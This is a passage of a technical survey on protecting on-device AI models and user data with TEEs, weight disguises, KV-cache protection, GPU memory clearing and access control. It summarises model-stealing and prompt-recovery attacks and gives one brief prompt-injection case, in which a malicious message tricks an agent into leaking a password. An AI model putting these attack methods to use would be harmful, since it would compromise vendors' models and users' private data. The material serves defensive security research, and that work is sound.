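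*No Privacy Left Outside* (Ziqi Zhang and colleagues, 2024) showed that an attacker with a public pretrained model could defeat earlier methods of splitting a model. The attacker copies the exposed weights into the public model, keeps the public values for the hidden weights, and trains the result on a little data. The TensorShield paper tested this attack on DarkneTZ with a ResNet-18 that recognizes 100 kinds of object. DarkneTZ failed to protect the model even with more than 85% of its weights in the TEE, so the share of weights hidden is a poor measure of security.

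Zhang and colleagues proposed TEESlice, which splits the model into private and public parts before training. The developer inserts small private "slices" into a public model and trains only the slices. The slices then contain all the private knowledge and run in the TEE, while the exposed weights are already public.

TEESlice can't protect a model already trained in the usual way, and it changes accuracy. In tests reported in *Amulet* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), TEESlice lowered ResNet-18's accuracy on the 100-class task from 74.68% to 71.53%, but raised that of AlexNet, an older network, from 55.63% to 60.11%.

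### Choosing tensors after training

TensorShield tries to find the best split for a finished model. It scores each tensor by multiplying two quantities:

criticality = average contribution to learning × (1 − similarity to the public model)

The similarity term compares which parts of an image the tensor responds to in the private and public models. A tensor with a similarity of 0.9 keeps a tenth of its score, because a thief can get nearly the same thing from the public model. TensorShield then simulates thefts and protects more tensors, starting with the highest-scoring, until the thief's accuracy is within one percentage point of what it would be with the whole model in the TEE.

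Sun and colleagues tested four image classifiers on a HiKey960 phone board with 64 MB of secure memory and a Raspberry Pi 3B+ with 32 MB. They assumed an attacker who knew the defense and the public model and could send queries equal to at most 1% of the training data. For the 100-class ResNet-18, TensorShield needed to protect only about 8% of the weights. Across all the tests, stolen models were 1.03 times as accurate as those stolen from a fully shielded model, and attempts to identify training examples did no better than they did against full shielding.

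On the HiKey960, ResNet-18 took 0.124 seconds per small image, compared with 0.299 seconds when it ran entirely in the TEE. With larger images, the times were 0.863 and 3.821 seconds.

The security results depend on how the theft is simulated, since TensorShield uses one kind of attack both to choose which tensors to protect and to test that choice. With larger images, the TEE's processor is too slow, so TensorShield also moves critical tensors to the GPU in disguised form, and their security then depends on the disguise. Sun and colleagues left language models for future work.

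### ArrowMatch and ArrowCloak

In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Pengli Wang and colleagues describe ArrowMatch, an attack on such disguises. It relies on the fact that fine-tuning usually changes the direction of a weight column only slightly. Suppose the public model's columns in the example are (3.1, 2.0) and (1.1, 3.9), and the TEE only scales and swaps the private ones, so the thief sees (3, 12) and (6, 4). Dividing each column's first number by its second gives 1.55 and 0.28 for the public model, and 0.25 and 1.5 for the disguised one. These ratios are close but in reverse order, which reveals the swap. The thief can then estimate the scales from the device's answers to queries.

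Huang and colleagues classify ArrowMatch as an execution-level attack, which is practical on a phone the attacker owns. It defeated five widely used defenses.

Wang's team responded with ArrowCloak, which adds the mask in step 2 of the example. The exposed columns now give ratios of 0.875 and 4, which match nothing in the public model. ArrowCloak reduced the success of the ArrowMatch attack almost to the black-box baseline.

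ArrowCloak was broken about a year after it appeared. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang and colleagues, August 2026) showed that its weakness is the single mask shared by every column. In the example, the mask's two entries add up to zero, so the disguised column (8, 2) sums to 10, twice the sum of the original (3, 2). In a layer with 768 rows, the mask affects one direction and leaves the other 767 untouched.

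Their attack, ArrowRevelio, estimates the mask's direction from all the columns together and removes it. It needs the public model and the disguised weights, but no queries or training data. Across six combinations of model and task, it correctly matched at least 99.92% of the columns. Recovered versions of the image classifier ViT-B/16 and the language models BERT-base and GPT-2 gave the same answers as the originals on 94.39 to 99.54% of classification tests.

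Wang's team argued that undoing ArrowCloak was as hard as solving Learning with Errors, a problem that underlies much modern cryptography. Proving this requires showing that anyone who could undo ArrowCloak could also solve Learning with Errors. According to Liu and colleagues, Wang's team only rewrote ArrowCloak's equations in a form similar to Learning with Errors, which does not prove anything about how hard ArrowCloak is to undo.

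Using more masks makes the model harder to recover but adds computation. With 512 masks on BERT-base, the recovered model agreed with the original on only 48.05% of tests in a two-answer task, about what guessing would give, though the attack still matched 99.98% of the columns. For a 768-by-768 layer, correcting for 512 masks takes 512 × (768 + 768) = 786,432 multiplications per input row. The layer itself takes only 589,824, so the TEE would do less work by running the layer itself without masks.

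### The September 2026 study of disguised language models

Zhou and colleagues showed that the weaknesses of ArrowCloak and similar schemes have a common cause. They described the weight changes in seven published schemes as combinations of four operations:

W̃ = (W + S + L) D Π

W̃ is the disguised matrix. S changes only a few scattered weights, L adds a mask built from a few directions and leaves the others unchanged, D scales the columns, and Π reorders them. None of these operations mixes the private columns with one another in a way that hides their directions.

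Zhou and colleagues' attack, Collapse, recovers the directions and then briefly trains the result. The attacker has the public model and labeled examples amounting to at most 1% of the training data, and can record the disguised weights each time the TEE changes its secret keys. They tested the attack on BERT, ViT and two Qwen2.5 language models, the largest with 1.54 billion weights. The table gives average accuracy over ten combinations of model and task.

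| Scheme | Change to the weights | Exposed model used as it stands | Model recovered by Collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNSplitter | Alters a few entries | 39.6% | 90.5% |
| LoRO | Adds a mask with few directions | 41.1% | 90.6% |
| TSQP | Scales columns | 40.5% | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard | Reorders columns | 41.0% | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak | Scales, masks and reorders columns | 41.0% | 90.3% |
| All four operations together | All of the above | 39.7% | 90.0% |

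The black-box baseline was 62.5% and the white-box baseline 91.1%, so a thief gained almost as much as he would have from the original weights. These tests covered each scheme's changes to the weights but not its full system, and each accuracy figure comes from a single run. Even so, the gap of nearly 30 points is too large and too consistent to be chance.

Changing the keys frequently can weaken the protection, because each change gives the attacker another masked version of the same weights. Collapse compares four of these versions to separate the masks from the model.

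Correction is also slow. In the study's Python prototype, one block of BERT took 923 milliseconds with ArrowCloak. Of that, the GPU took about 6 milliseconds, while data transfers and correction in the TEE took 850. A product would use faster code, but it would still have to move data in and out of the TEE at every layer.

Zhou and colleagues propose a stronger disguise that mixes both rows and columns. It lowered Collapse's average accuracy to 62.2%, about the black-box level, with roughly the same overhead as ArrowCloak. They do not claim that the disguise is secure in general, and they did not test it against a version of Collapse adapted to it. Such an attack might succeed, since ArrowCloak also stopped the attack it was designed to stop but was later vulnerable to Collapse.

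### What a low score for the exposed model means

The accuracy of an exposed model can be misleading, as it is with NNSplitter, which alters about 0.002% of the weights and keeps their original values in the TEE. That would be about 1,700 of the 86 million weights in ViT-Base. The exposed model scored 1.94% on a task with 100 classes, where guessing gives 1%. After Collapse, it scored 90.28%, compared with 90.44% for the white-box baseline.

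The low score shows only that the altered weights matter to the calculation. The other 99.998% of the weights remain in plain form. A thief who finds the altered weights can replace them with public values and retrain the model. Zheng, Li and Ding (2026) explain in *MirageNet* that altered weights can be easy to find because trained weights form a smooth curve when sorted, and the altered ones stand out as clusters.

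Scaling has the same effect without removing any weights. TSQP's exposed ViT-Base scored only 0.88%, but scaling had not changed the direction of any column, and Collapse raised the accuracy to 89.44%. A developer who tests only whether the exposed file works would approve both schemes. The useful test compares the accuracy a thief can reach by repairing the exposed model with the accuracy he could reach from the public model alone.

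### MirageNet

MirageNet (January 2026) disguises convolutional networks using a method called ConvShatter, which subtracts a secret combination of random filters from each filter in a layer. It sends the modified filters outside the TEE, along with the random filters mixed with decoys, and reorders the channels. The TEE stores which filters to combine and adds their results back.

Zheng and colleagues tested AlexNet, VGG16 and two sizes of ResNet against an attacker with up to 10% of the training data. They report the stolen model's accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline. It was 2.60 without protection, 1.95 with ShadowNet, 1.14 with GroupCover (an earlier scheme that mixes groups of weights) and 0.56 with MirageNet. MirageNet ran at about 71% of the speed of their baseline TEE-and-GPU system, compared with 56% for GroupCover, and did not change the protected model's accuracy.

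A thief can always ignore the disguised weights and reach 1.00, so a lower result, such as 0.56, means that the attack used those weights badly. It does not mean that MirageNet protects better than a sealed TEE.

The published algorithm also subtracts the same combination, C, from every filter in a layer. Since (W₁ − C) − (W₂ − C) = W₁ − W₂, the differences between the original filters remain exposed, apart from the order of their channels. ArrowCloak was broken because it used this kind of shared mask, and Zheng and colleagues did not test an attack that exploits this weakness. Their abstract also still has a drafting note beside its overhead figure, which is another reason to treat the results as provisional.

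### Amulet's claim of zero leakage

Amulet, from December 2025, uses dense random matrices that mix every row and column. It can afford them because it leaves the disguise in place from one layer to the next. For layer i, the TEE sends out

W̃ᵢ = Qᵢ₋₁⁻¹ Wᵢ Qᵢ

where the Q matrices are secret. The disguised input is P X Qᵢ₋₁, with P another secret matrix. When the GPU multiplies the two, Qᵢ₋₁ and its inverse cancel, which leaves P (X Wᵢ) Qᵢ. This is already in the right form for the next layer. The TEE handles only the input at the start and the answer at the end.

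Mao and colleagues tested 12 models, from AlexNet to the largest GPT-2, on a laptop with an Intel TEE and an Nvidia GPU. Inference took 2.8 to 4.8 times as long as on an unprotected GPU, but was 8 to 9 times as fast as running the model entirely in the TEE. Storage grew by 32% for ResNet-18 and by 204% for ResNet-152. The TEE also has to prepare new random material for every request. This took 0.72 seconds for the smallest GPT-2, but the device can do it while idle.

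Amulet claims that the mutual information between the weights and everything visible outside the TEE is zero, so an attacker who saw all of it would learn nothing about the weights. The proof assumes that the masks are secret, independent and uniformly random, that some of them are fresh for each request, and that the TEE itself leaks nothing. It does not cover what an attacker can learn from the model's answers, each of which Amulet limits to a label.

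The September 2026 attack does not apply directly to Amulet, because Collapse needs column directions that survive the disguise and Amulet's matrices mix them thoroughly. Zhou and colleagues did not test Amulet, so their results don't show whether it is secure. Their results do show that defenses need testing against attacks designed for them. Mao and colleagues compared the statistics of the original and disguised weights, which is a much weaker test.

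Amulet's own formulas also contradict the claim of zero leakage. ReLU, a common network operation, replaces negative numbers with zero. The GPU can do this correctly only if the disguised values keep their signs, so an attacker can see what share of the original values were negative.

Another leak directly reveals information about a language model's weights. An attention block, the part that relates words to one another, contains two matrices, W_v and W_o. Amulet uses the same secret matrix N on both sides of the block, so multiplying the disguised versions of the two matrices gives N⁻¹ (W_v W_o) N. The diagonal entries of this product have the same sum as those of W_v W_o, whatever N is, so anyone with the disguised file can calculate that sum. The proof does not cover this leak because it assumes that the masks on either side are independent.

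These leaks alone are not enough to recover the weights, and Amulet may still be much harder to undo than ArrowCloak. But nobody has proved that an attack on Amulet is impossible, so its protection depends on such an attack being difficult.

### When to split a model

Isolating the whole model is the better choice if the TEE can hold it and either use the accelerator or run the model fast enough without one. Full isolation doesn't depend on disguising weights outside the TEE, and it can be faster too. TZ-LLM, which isolates the whole model, increased the average wait for the first token by less than 30%, while Amulet, which disguises the weights, took at least 2.8 times as long as unprotected inference. The hardware and baselines differ, but disguising weights has no clear speed advantage once the TEE can use the accelerator.

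If the whole model cannot be isolated, splitting it is defensible when everything outside the TEE is already public, as in TEESlice. The developer has to plan for this before training and accept some change in accuracy. For a model that is already trained, a partition like TensorShield's is reasonable if the developer could tolerate the model being stolen and the exposed part gives no measurable advantage to a thief who has the public model and knows the defense.

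Developers should not rely on disguise alone to protect a valuable model fine-tuned from a public one. If such a model doesn't fit in the TEE, they should use a smaller model, choose different hardware or keep the model on a server.

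## Protecting inputs, intermediate results and leftovers in memory

A private input usually starts in memory that the operating system controls, and attackers can take over the operating system even on current phones. *OEMpocalypse Now* (Maar, 2026) describes ways for an ordinary Android app to gain root access on Samsung's Galaxy S23 to S26 series and on recent Xiaomi and Oppo phones. An attacker who controls the kernel can bypass the camera permission and the on-screen camera indicator, since both depend on Android.

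### From the camera to the answer

When a phone takes a picture, the camera interface writes the frame by DMA into a buffer in DRAM. The kernel can read that buffer, and so can any other DMA device that the IOMMU allows. A chip can block both by assigning the camera interface to the secure world and placing its buffer in secure memory. The kernel then can't read the frame or make the interface write it elsewhere. On the sensor prototype, the bus controller that filters access to RAM can also reserve the camera's serial port for the secure world.

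The secure world then needs a camera driver. *LEAP* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021) warns that phone drivers are often complicated and closed-source, so they are difficult to move into the secure world, and each one adds to the trusted code. With a protected buffer, most of the driver can stay in Android. The memory controller or IOMMU lets the camera write to the buffer and the NPU read from it, but blocks normal-world software from doing either. Many phones already use such buffers to keep copy-protected video away from apps.

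Preprocessing code then resizes the frame, which creates another copy. Huang and colleagues describe an attack that repackaged Android apps with malicious code in this step. The attack reduced the model's accuracy, but code inserted there could also copy the frame. Preprocessing should therefore run in the isolated environment with the model.

A prompt built from messages is harder to protect because isolated inference covers only the copy in the prompt, and the original messages remain in an app's database.

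The model's answer has to leave the isolated environment, and the input could leak through the same channel. Android restricts this channel for services that listen for a spoken wake word. In e Foundation's copy of Android's source code, the system uses such a service only if it runs in an isolated process, which has no permissions of its own. Another file in that copy limits the size of the data that accompanies a detection. These rules restrict the service, but an attacker who controls the kernel can still read the service's memory.

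| Step | Buffer | Possible readers | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture | Camera's DMA buffer | Kernel; other DMA devices | Camera in the secure world, or a protected buffer |
| Preprocessing | Resized image or tokenized prompt | The app and its libraries; kernel | Preprocessing in the isolated environment |
| Inference | Activations and KV cache | Kernel; DMA devices | Isolated inference, with control over the accelerator |
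| Work on the accelerator | Accelerator's internal memory | The next job | Clearing between jobs |
| Answer | Output buffer | The receiving app; kernel | Limits on the answer's size, form and destination |

### LEAP's exclusive use of devices

LEAP is a research design that gives an isolated app exclusive use of a device such as a sensor or GPU. The app runs in a sandbox in the normal world, with its own processor core, its own memory and a small version of Linux. It can therefore use ordinary Linux drivers. Like ASGARD, LEAP uses second-stage page tables to control access to a device's registers. A handover works as follows:

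1. The sandbox asks Android for the device. If nobody is using the device, Android unloads its driver.
2. A small addition to the monitor firmware removes the device's registers from Android's second-stage table and adds them to the sandbox's table.
3. The sandbox loads its own driver, checks that nobody has altered it, and uses the device. The SMMU restricts the device's DMA.
4. When the sandbox has finished, it unloads the driver and the firmware returns the device to Android.

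Neither Android nor another sandbox can read from the device between steps 2 and 4. Android can block the device's release, but this doesn't expose any data.

The design works only for devices that Android can give up for a few seconds and whose drivers it can unload separately. This rules out USB devices, which share a driver. Android uses the GPU to draw the screen, so LEAP handles the GPU differently by pausing it, which briefly freezes the display. The prototype ran on a HiKey960 board with a GPU, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Whether the design would work with a phone's built-in camera depends on how separate the camera's driver is.

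Second-stage tables slowed programs in the sandbox by about 1% on average. Starting a sandbox took 0.53 seconds and shutting it down took 0.63. Copying 64 KB between Android and the sandbox took 17 milliseconds, and copying 4 MB took 39 milliseconds, so even a small image adds a noticeable delay if it has to come from Android. Sun and colleagues assume that the drivers in the sandbox have no bugs, and exclude physical attacks and cache side channels.

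### What activations and the KV cache reveal

An attacker who reads the activations or the KV cache can often reconstruct the input. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, x, and multiplies it by weight matrices to calculate the entries for the KV cache. Suppose x = (1, 2) and the matrix W has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). The cache then stores v = xW = (4, 3). Anyone who knows W can calculate its inverse, which has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2), and recover x = vW⁻¹ = (1, 2). The attacker then looks up which token has that representation.

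This calculation works well only on a model's first layer, and many newer models use matrices that have no inverse. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that works on any layer. The attacker runs a copy of the model on likely tokens, picks the token whose cache entries best match the stolen ones, and repeats this for the next position.

Luo and colleagues tested the attack on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They scored how close the recovered text was in meaning to the original, where 1 is identical. When the attacker had the exact weights and had studied the model beforehand, the scores for five models were between 0.983 and 1, whether the stolen entries came from the first, middle or last layer. A simpler attack continues the conversation from the stolen cache and gets the model to repeat it. It scored 0.58 on average, which is enough to reveal the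 subject of many conversations.

Keeping the weights secret makes prompts harder to recover, but much less so if the model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. When the attacker had only that public model, the score was 0.894 for the first layer, 0.258 for the middle one and 0.762 for the last. When the attacker had only a separately trained model, the score was below 0.1.

Activations can also reveal a model's input, even deep inside the model. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, recovered a 4,112-token medical prompt from the middle layer of Llama-3-8B with a token-matching score of 86.88 out of 100. They also trained a separate model to translate activations into text without access to the target's weights, and it scored 81.6 on prompts of about 1,000 tokens. A design that runs a language model's first layers in a TEE and sends their output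 to an unprotected GPU may therefore expose most of the prompt.

Dong and colleagues tried four defenses: storing the activations less precisely, randomly dropping some values, and adding noise in two ways. None stopped the translation attack without making the model much less useful.

Luo and colleagues propose disguising the KV cache. Their system, KV-Cloak, stores each block of cache entries K as

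K′ = S P K M

where S and M are secret matrices and P shuffles the tokens into a new random order each time. A block of 16 tokens has about 21 trillion possible orders. Without the shuffling, an attacker who could submit chosen prompts could work out S and M. KV-Cloak mostly added less than 1% to the response time and reduced the recovered text to noise in their tests. As with disguised weights, success against known attacks doesn't rule out a better one.

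KV-Cloak is meant for servers, where a cache can reach hundreds of gigabytes and ordinary encryption would be too slow. A phone's cache is much smaller. At 16-bit precision, Llama-3-8B's cache takes 128 KB per token, or 64 MB for 512 tokens. The board that runs TZ-LLM decrypts 8 GB of weights in 0.9 seconds, so at the same speed it could encrypt this cache in about 7 milliseconds. A phone can therefore keep the cache in isolated memory while the model runs and encrypt it with a standard cipher if it has to be moved out of that memory.

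An AI service that several apps share also needs a separate cache for each app. *CachePrune* (2026) explains that if users share a cache, one of them can test whether another has entered a particular text, because a matching prompt gets a faster answer. Separate caches prevent this but use more memory and save less computation.

### LeftoverLocals

A job on an accelerator can leave data in memory that the next job can read. Trail of Bits' *LeftoverLocals* (January 2024) disclosed this problem in GPUs from Apple, Qualcomm, AMD and Imagination. These GPUs did not clear their local memory, a small, fast area inside the GPU, between jobs. Another app could read the leftover data without special privileges, and the MMU could not prevent this because the data was not in main memory.

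On a large AMD desktop GPU, each job leaked about 5.5 MB. A language model with seven billion weights ran about 33 jobs per query, which exposed about 181 MB. The researchers used this data to identify the model and reconstruct its answers as it generated them, with a few words missing or wrong. To simplify the demonstration, they had replaced one of the inference program's routines with a more typical version. A phone's smaller GPU would leak less per job.

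INCIBE's *CVE-2023-4969* (2024), an entry in the Spanish cybersecurity institute's database, rates the flaw's severity 6.5 out of 10. Apple fixed it in the A17 and M3 chips. Trail of Bits found that an older iPad no longer leaked data, but an M2 MacBook Air still did. Qualcomm issued new firmware for some devices, and Imagination fixed its driver software. Nvidia and Arm said their GPUs were not affected.

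AMD's fix took longer. According to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, the company began releasing driver updates in May 2024 and still had some scheduled for October 2025. The updates add a mode that prevents processes from running on the GPU at the same time and clears data between them. An administrator has to turn this mode on, and AMD expects it to slow down systems where several processes would otherwise share the GPU.

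Developers can protect their own GPU programs by overwriting local memory with zeros at the end of each job. A compiler may remove these writes because nothing in the program reads the zeros afterward. Trail of Bits recommends marking the memory as "volatile" so the compiler keeps the writes, but warns that checking the finished GPU code is difficult.

### Other leftovers and how to clear them

Ordinary system software makes copies that the developer may not know about:

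| Leftover | How the data gets there | How to prevent or remove it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap | Linux compresses idle memory pages or moves them to flash | Lock private buffers in RAM | Less memory for other apps |
| Crash dump | The system saves part of a program's memory when it fails | Exclude private buffers from dumps | Less information for finding bugs |
| Log | Debugging code records prompts or answers | Remove this code from released versions | Less information for support staff |
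| Temporary file in flash | The app saves an image or prompt | Encrypt the file and later destroy its key | Time to encrypt the file |
| RAM after a reset | RAM can keep its contents through a restart | Clear it before the main firmware starts | A slightly slower start |

Destroying a file's encryption key works better than overwriting the file, because flash storage often writes new data to a different place and leaves the old data intact.

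Clearing memory takes little time compared with inference. If a phone can write 4 GB per second, it can overwrite the 64 MB cache in about 17 milliseconds. The sensor's 192 KB of normal RAM holds 49,152 four-byte words. Even if each word takes four processor cycles, a 110 MHz processor can clear all of it in less than 2 milliseconds, while classifying an image takes 1.2 seconds.

The order of the steps matters:

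1. Stop the job and wait for all DMA transfers to finish, since a late transfer could write private data into a buffer that the system has already cleared.
2. Overwrite the input, activations, KV cache and output, including any copies on the stack.
3. Flush the processor's caches so that the zeros reach main memory.
4. Clear the accelerator's internal memory, or reset the accelerator.
5. Return the memory and the accelerator to the operating system.

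A crash can interrupt this sequence, which is another reason to clear memory at every start. Restarting a process is a simpler way to discard data that its code failed to clear. For this reason, the compatibility rules in Android Open Source Project's *Android 14* strongly recommend restarting the wake-word process at least once an hour or after every 30 activations, whichever comes first.

### AISeal

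*Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI* (Ang and Jiang, 2026) introduced Google's AISeal on October 7, 2026. AISeal is a protected virtual machine that runs on pKVM and is meant to hold personal databases, AI models and agents (assistants that carry out tasks). It addresses the problem with prompts built from messages by keeping the stored data in the same protected environment as the software that uses it. Google designed it to keep that data secret even if an attacker takes over Android.

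For example, an agent could look up the user's appointments in the database, have a model summarize them and send only the summary to Android. Internal access rules control how the agent, database and model interact, and outbound limits should block everything except the intended answer.

Only part of this design is ready. Google's *What's New in Android Security and Privacy in 2026* (2026) lists AISeal as a feature of Android 17. AISeal's database currently uses AppSearch, Android's search library, and phone makers can substitute their own. Running models inside AISeal depends on "future integrations" with AICore, the system service that runs the Gemini Nano model on phones with Android 14 or later (Google, *About Android AICore*). Until those integrations exist, an agent that needs AICore has to send private data outside the virtual machine, where a compromised kernel could read it.

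Several services share one virtual machine to save memory and battery power. pKVM separates them from Android but not from one another, so a flaw in the virtual machine's kernel could let one service read another's data. According to Google's *Android Security*, pKVM has achieved SESIP Level 5, a demanding security certification. The certification applies to the hypervisor and is little evidence that the databases, agents and access rules running on top of it are secure.

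Outbound limits also can't easily separate leaks from legitimate answers. A malicious message might trick an agent into including a password in its summary, and the summary would still have the expected form.

### Private data in a vendor's closed model

A user may want to analyze medical photos or messages with a model whose vendor keeps its weights secret. Isolation hides the weights from the user, and the user's data from other apps and a compromised operating system. The vendor's own code still has to read the data, and isolation can make misuse harder to notice because the user can't look inside the isolated environment.

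LEAP is an example of this problem. The developer encrypts the sandbox's contents, and the sandbox can use Wi-Fi directly. That protects the developer's model, but dishonest code could send the user's photos to a server without Android seeing them. The user's side needs different rules:

- The environment has no network access while it holds private data.
- It keeps nothing after the session unless the user agrees.
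- It sends answers only to the app that the user chose.

Attestation lets a vendor check a realm before sending the weights. It also lets the user check that the realm runs a particular program, but this is useful only if someone trustworthy has inspected that program. A vendor could publish the inference code and keep only the weights secret. Weights alone can't open a network connection, so inspectors could confirm from the code that the program can send data out only through its answers. Islet, an open-source project for Arm's CCA, combines attestation with secure delivery of models and with storage that only the same realm can decrypt.

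The form of the answer limits how much a malicious model could leak. A label from a list of ten carries at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. With a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, each token can carry about 17 bits, so a 200-token answer can carry about 3,400 bits, or 425 bytes, which is enough for a name, an address and a card number. The vendor receives this information only if the answer leaves the phone, but if the app sends answers back to the vendor, for example to improve the product, isolation can't prevent the leak.

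When one company supplies the model, the hypervisor and the phone's updates, the user has to trust that company anyway. AISeal can protect a Google user from an attacker who has broken into Android, but provides much less protection from Google itself.

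## Rules for who may load, run, change or copy the weights

Memory isolation limits which software can reach the weights, but a product also needs rules for what each person and program may do with them. For example, the company that trained a camera's model may want customers to run it, technicians to update it and nobody to copy it. Access control means checking every request, such as a call from an app to run the model, against these rules.

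### Eight separate rights

Suppose that the sensor prototype becomes a product. One company makes the device, another owns the model, and an app in the ordinary firmware requests classifications for the user. A reasonable policy for the weights would be:

| Right | Device maker | Model owner | App | User | Service technician |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decrypt the stored model | Only through secure firmware that it has signed | Supplies the key | No | No | No |
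| Run the model | On test units | Decides who may run it and how often | Passes on the user's signed requests | Yes, up to a limit | Only a self-test with fixed images |
| Read the raw weights | No | Not on the device; it has the original | No | No | No |
| Update the model | Delivers updates | Signs new versions | Can download a signed file | Can postpone an update | Can install a signed file |
| Roll back to an old version | No | Yes, by signing the old weights as a new version | No | No | No |
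| Export a copy | Encrypted file only | Not on the device | No | Encrypted backup only | No |
| Debug the device | Yes, after the device has erased the model and its key | No | No | No | Error logs only |
| Delete the model | When it refurbishes a returned device | Yes, by signed order | Only the decrypted working copy | Yes | With the user's consent |

On the device, only the secure firmware and the approved inference code handle plaintext weights. The right to decrypt weights is separate from the right to read them because the secure firmware can decrypt a model into protected memory without giving anyone the weights.

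Some of the other rights can also let someone read the weights. A technician with full debugger access could copy them from RAM. Someone who could install an old firmware version might use a known bug in it to do the same, and someone who could install unsigned inference code could make it print the weights. To prevent reading, the policy therefore has to restrict debugging, updates and rollback too.

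The model owner still needs a way to restore the old weights if a new version performs badly. If the owner signs the old weights under a higher version number, the device can accept them without lowering its rollback counter. The user's images need separate rules that let the user decide who gets access.

### A check that nobody can go around

Suppose an app stores its model as an ordinary file and contacts a license server before each use. The phone's owner can copy the file and run it in another program that never contacts the server. If the developer encrypts the file but leaves the license check in the app, the owner can modify the app so that the check always succeeds.

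The component that enforces the rules must control every path to the weights, and the people it restricts must be unable to change it. Security engineers call such a component a reference monitor and try to keep it small enough to examine thoroughly. The US standards agency NIST lists access enforcement separately, as AC-3, in its catalog of security controls.

A right to run the model should not include a right to read its weights. The sensor's user needs only a label, and the owner can limit the number of labels or stop providing them. Once someone has copied the weights, the owner can't limit how often that person runs them or take the copy back.

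A device also needs a separate check on who may run a model. Pastuszak ran an encrypted Apple model without authorization by calling its prediction functions from a debugger, even though the weights stayed encrypted in storage.

### File permissions, app sandboxes and SELinux

Linux records which users may read, write or execute each file. The execute permission applies to programs, but a model file is data, so a program has to read the file to run the model. File permissions alone therefore can't let a program run a model without also letting it read the weights.

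A developer can separate the right to run a model from the right to read its weights with an inference service that runs under its own user account. Only that account can read the model file. Other programs send inputs to the service and receive answers.

Android gives each app a separate user ID, which keeps other apps out of its private files. This doesn't protect a model from code inside the same app. An advertising library, for example, normally runs with the app's permissions, so it can read any model the app can read.

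The administrator account, root, can normally ignore file permissions. SELinux, which Android and many Linux products use, adds rules that apply to root too. The kernel attaches a label to each process and file, and a policy lists what processes with one label may do to files with another. On a Linux camera, for example, the policy could let only processes labeled as the inference service read files labeled as model weights. An attacker who took over the camera's web server could not then open the weights, even if the server ran as root.

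The policy also has to block direct reads of the storage partition, because a process that can read the whole partition can get the weights without opening the model file. Secure boot should verify the policy, or an attacker could replace it before a restart. Checking the rules adds little running time, so most of the work is in writing and testing them. The kernel enforces the rules, so an attacker who controls the kernel can ignore them.

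### A signature check before a program can read the weights

SELinux identifies a program by its label, which normally depends on how the system installed and started it. Thistle, a company that makes security software for connected devices, documents a design for Linux boards that checks the program's signature instead:

1. A loader program passes the encrypted model to a small application in TrustZone's secure world.
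2. This application decrypts the model with a key from secure storage. The plaintext goes into a buffer in the Linux kernel, and the loader never receives it.
3. The inference program opens the buffer as if it were an ordinary file and asks to map it into its memory, read-only.
4. A kernel module checks the program's signature and refuses the request if the program isn't approved.

An existing inference engine needs few changes because the buffer looks like a file. But the plaintext is in normal-world memory, so the design relies on five other protections to keep a privileged attacker away from it:

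- Kernel lockdown, in its "confidentiality" mode, stops even root from reading kernel memory.
- The strictest setting for ptrace, Linux's debugging interface, stops any program from attaching to another as a debugger.
- Forced module signing keeps unapproved code out of the kernel.
- Secure boot verifies the kernel at startup.
- A feature called dm-verity detects changes to the system partition as the device reads it.

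Thistle warns that, without these settings, a privileged attacker can bypass the signature check entirely. An engineer should also confirm that the check covers every library the inference program loads, since malicious code in an unsigned library would have the same access to the buffer as the program does. The design uses AES in counter mode, which does not detect altered ciphertext, so the model file needs a separate integrity check.

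Even with all the settings in place, a kernel exploit could expose the buffer. The approved program can also read every weight, so a bug in it could leak them. Designs that keep the plaintext in the secure world or a virtual machine protect better against a compromised kernel, but they require much more work on the inference software and the accelerator. Thistle's design suits a company that controls the whole Linux image and can't make those changes. Its documentation describes the mechanism but includes no running times or attack tests.

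### Weights that work only with a key

An ordinary app developer can't install kernel modules on customers' phones, but can make a model useless outside one app. *MMGuard*, by Hua, Li and Wang, describes a tool that does this automatically. The tool creates a secret from a message that only the developer knows, expands the secret into a long series of pseudorandom numbers, and subtracts these from the weights of selected layers. When the app runs the model, it supplies the same numbers as an extra input, and the model adds them back.

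For example, if a weight is 5 and the corresponding key number is 9, the file stores 5 − 9 = −4. Adding the right key number gives −4 + 9 = 5, while adding a wrong key number of 2 would give −2. A thief who copies only the file gets a model that misclassifies images.

MMGuard also hashes the model at startup and stops the app if the hash differs from a stored value. It uses MD5, but attackers can create two different files with the same MD5 hash, so a new product should use a stronger hash function.

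These changes made startup 50 to 69% longer on five image classifiers. They added 449 milliseconds on average, from 112 for MobileNet to 952 for ResNet50. Part of the delay comes from adding an extra input to every convolution layer to hide which layers' weights have changed. Each classification took at most 16 milliseconds, or 3%, longer.

Hua and colleagues report that the tool protected 37 of 58 Android apps without help from their developers. The survey by Huang and colleagues gives 37 of 43, perhaps from a different version of the work. Most failures involved file formats, model types or operations that the prototype did not support.

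MMGuard is weak because the app enforces the rule on hardware that the attacker may own. Huang and colleagues point out that an attacker can reverse engineer, repackage or monitor the code that generates the key and restores the weights. Hua and colleagues suggest keeping the secret in TrustZone or on a server, but the ordinary inference library still receives the key numbers for each run. If the model began as a public one, a thief might not need those numbers, because retraining could repair the altered layers, as it did with NNSplitter.

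A newer design gives each user a separate credential. In *A Model Obfuscation and Controllable Authorization Scheme for Deep Learning* (2026), the model owner scales certain values in the network by a secret number α, and a later layer has to multiply them by 1/α to correct them. The owner splits this correction into two factors:

1/α = r_emb × r_key

The first factor, r_emb, is part of the weights that users receive. The owner derives the second, r_key, from a master key and gives it to each user in an encrypted credential. If α is 0.5, the correction is 2, which the owner might split into r_emb = 0.5 and r_key = 4. Without the credential, the values come out at a quarter of their proper size.

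Separate credentials let the owner decide who gets access, but if one user extracts r_key, it works for everyone with the same model file. All users of that file need the same r_key, because r_emb is already fixed in the weights.

A lock inside the model makes more sense as a second layer of protection. *Re-Key-Free, Risky-Free* (2025) argues that a TEE protects the environment where a model runs, while a lock in the weights limits their use even if they leave that environment. It proposes AdaLoc, a lock meant to keep working as the owner repeatedly adapts the model to new data.

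### Keys released after attestation

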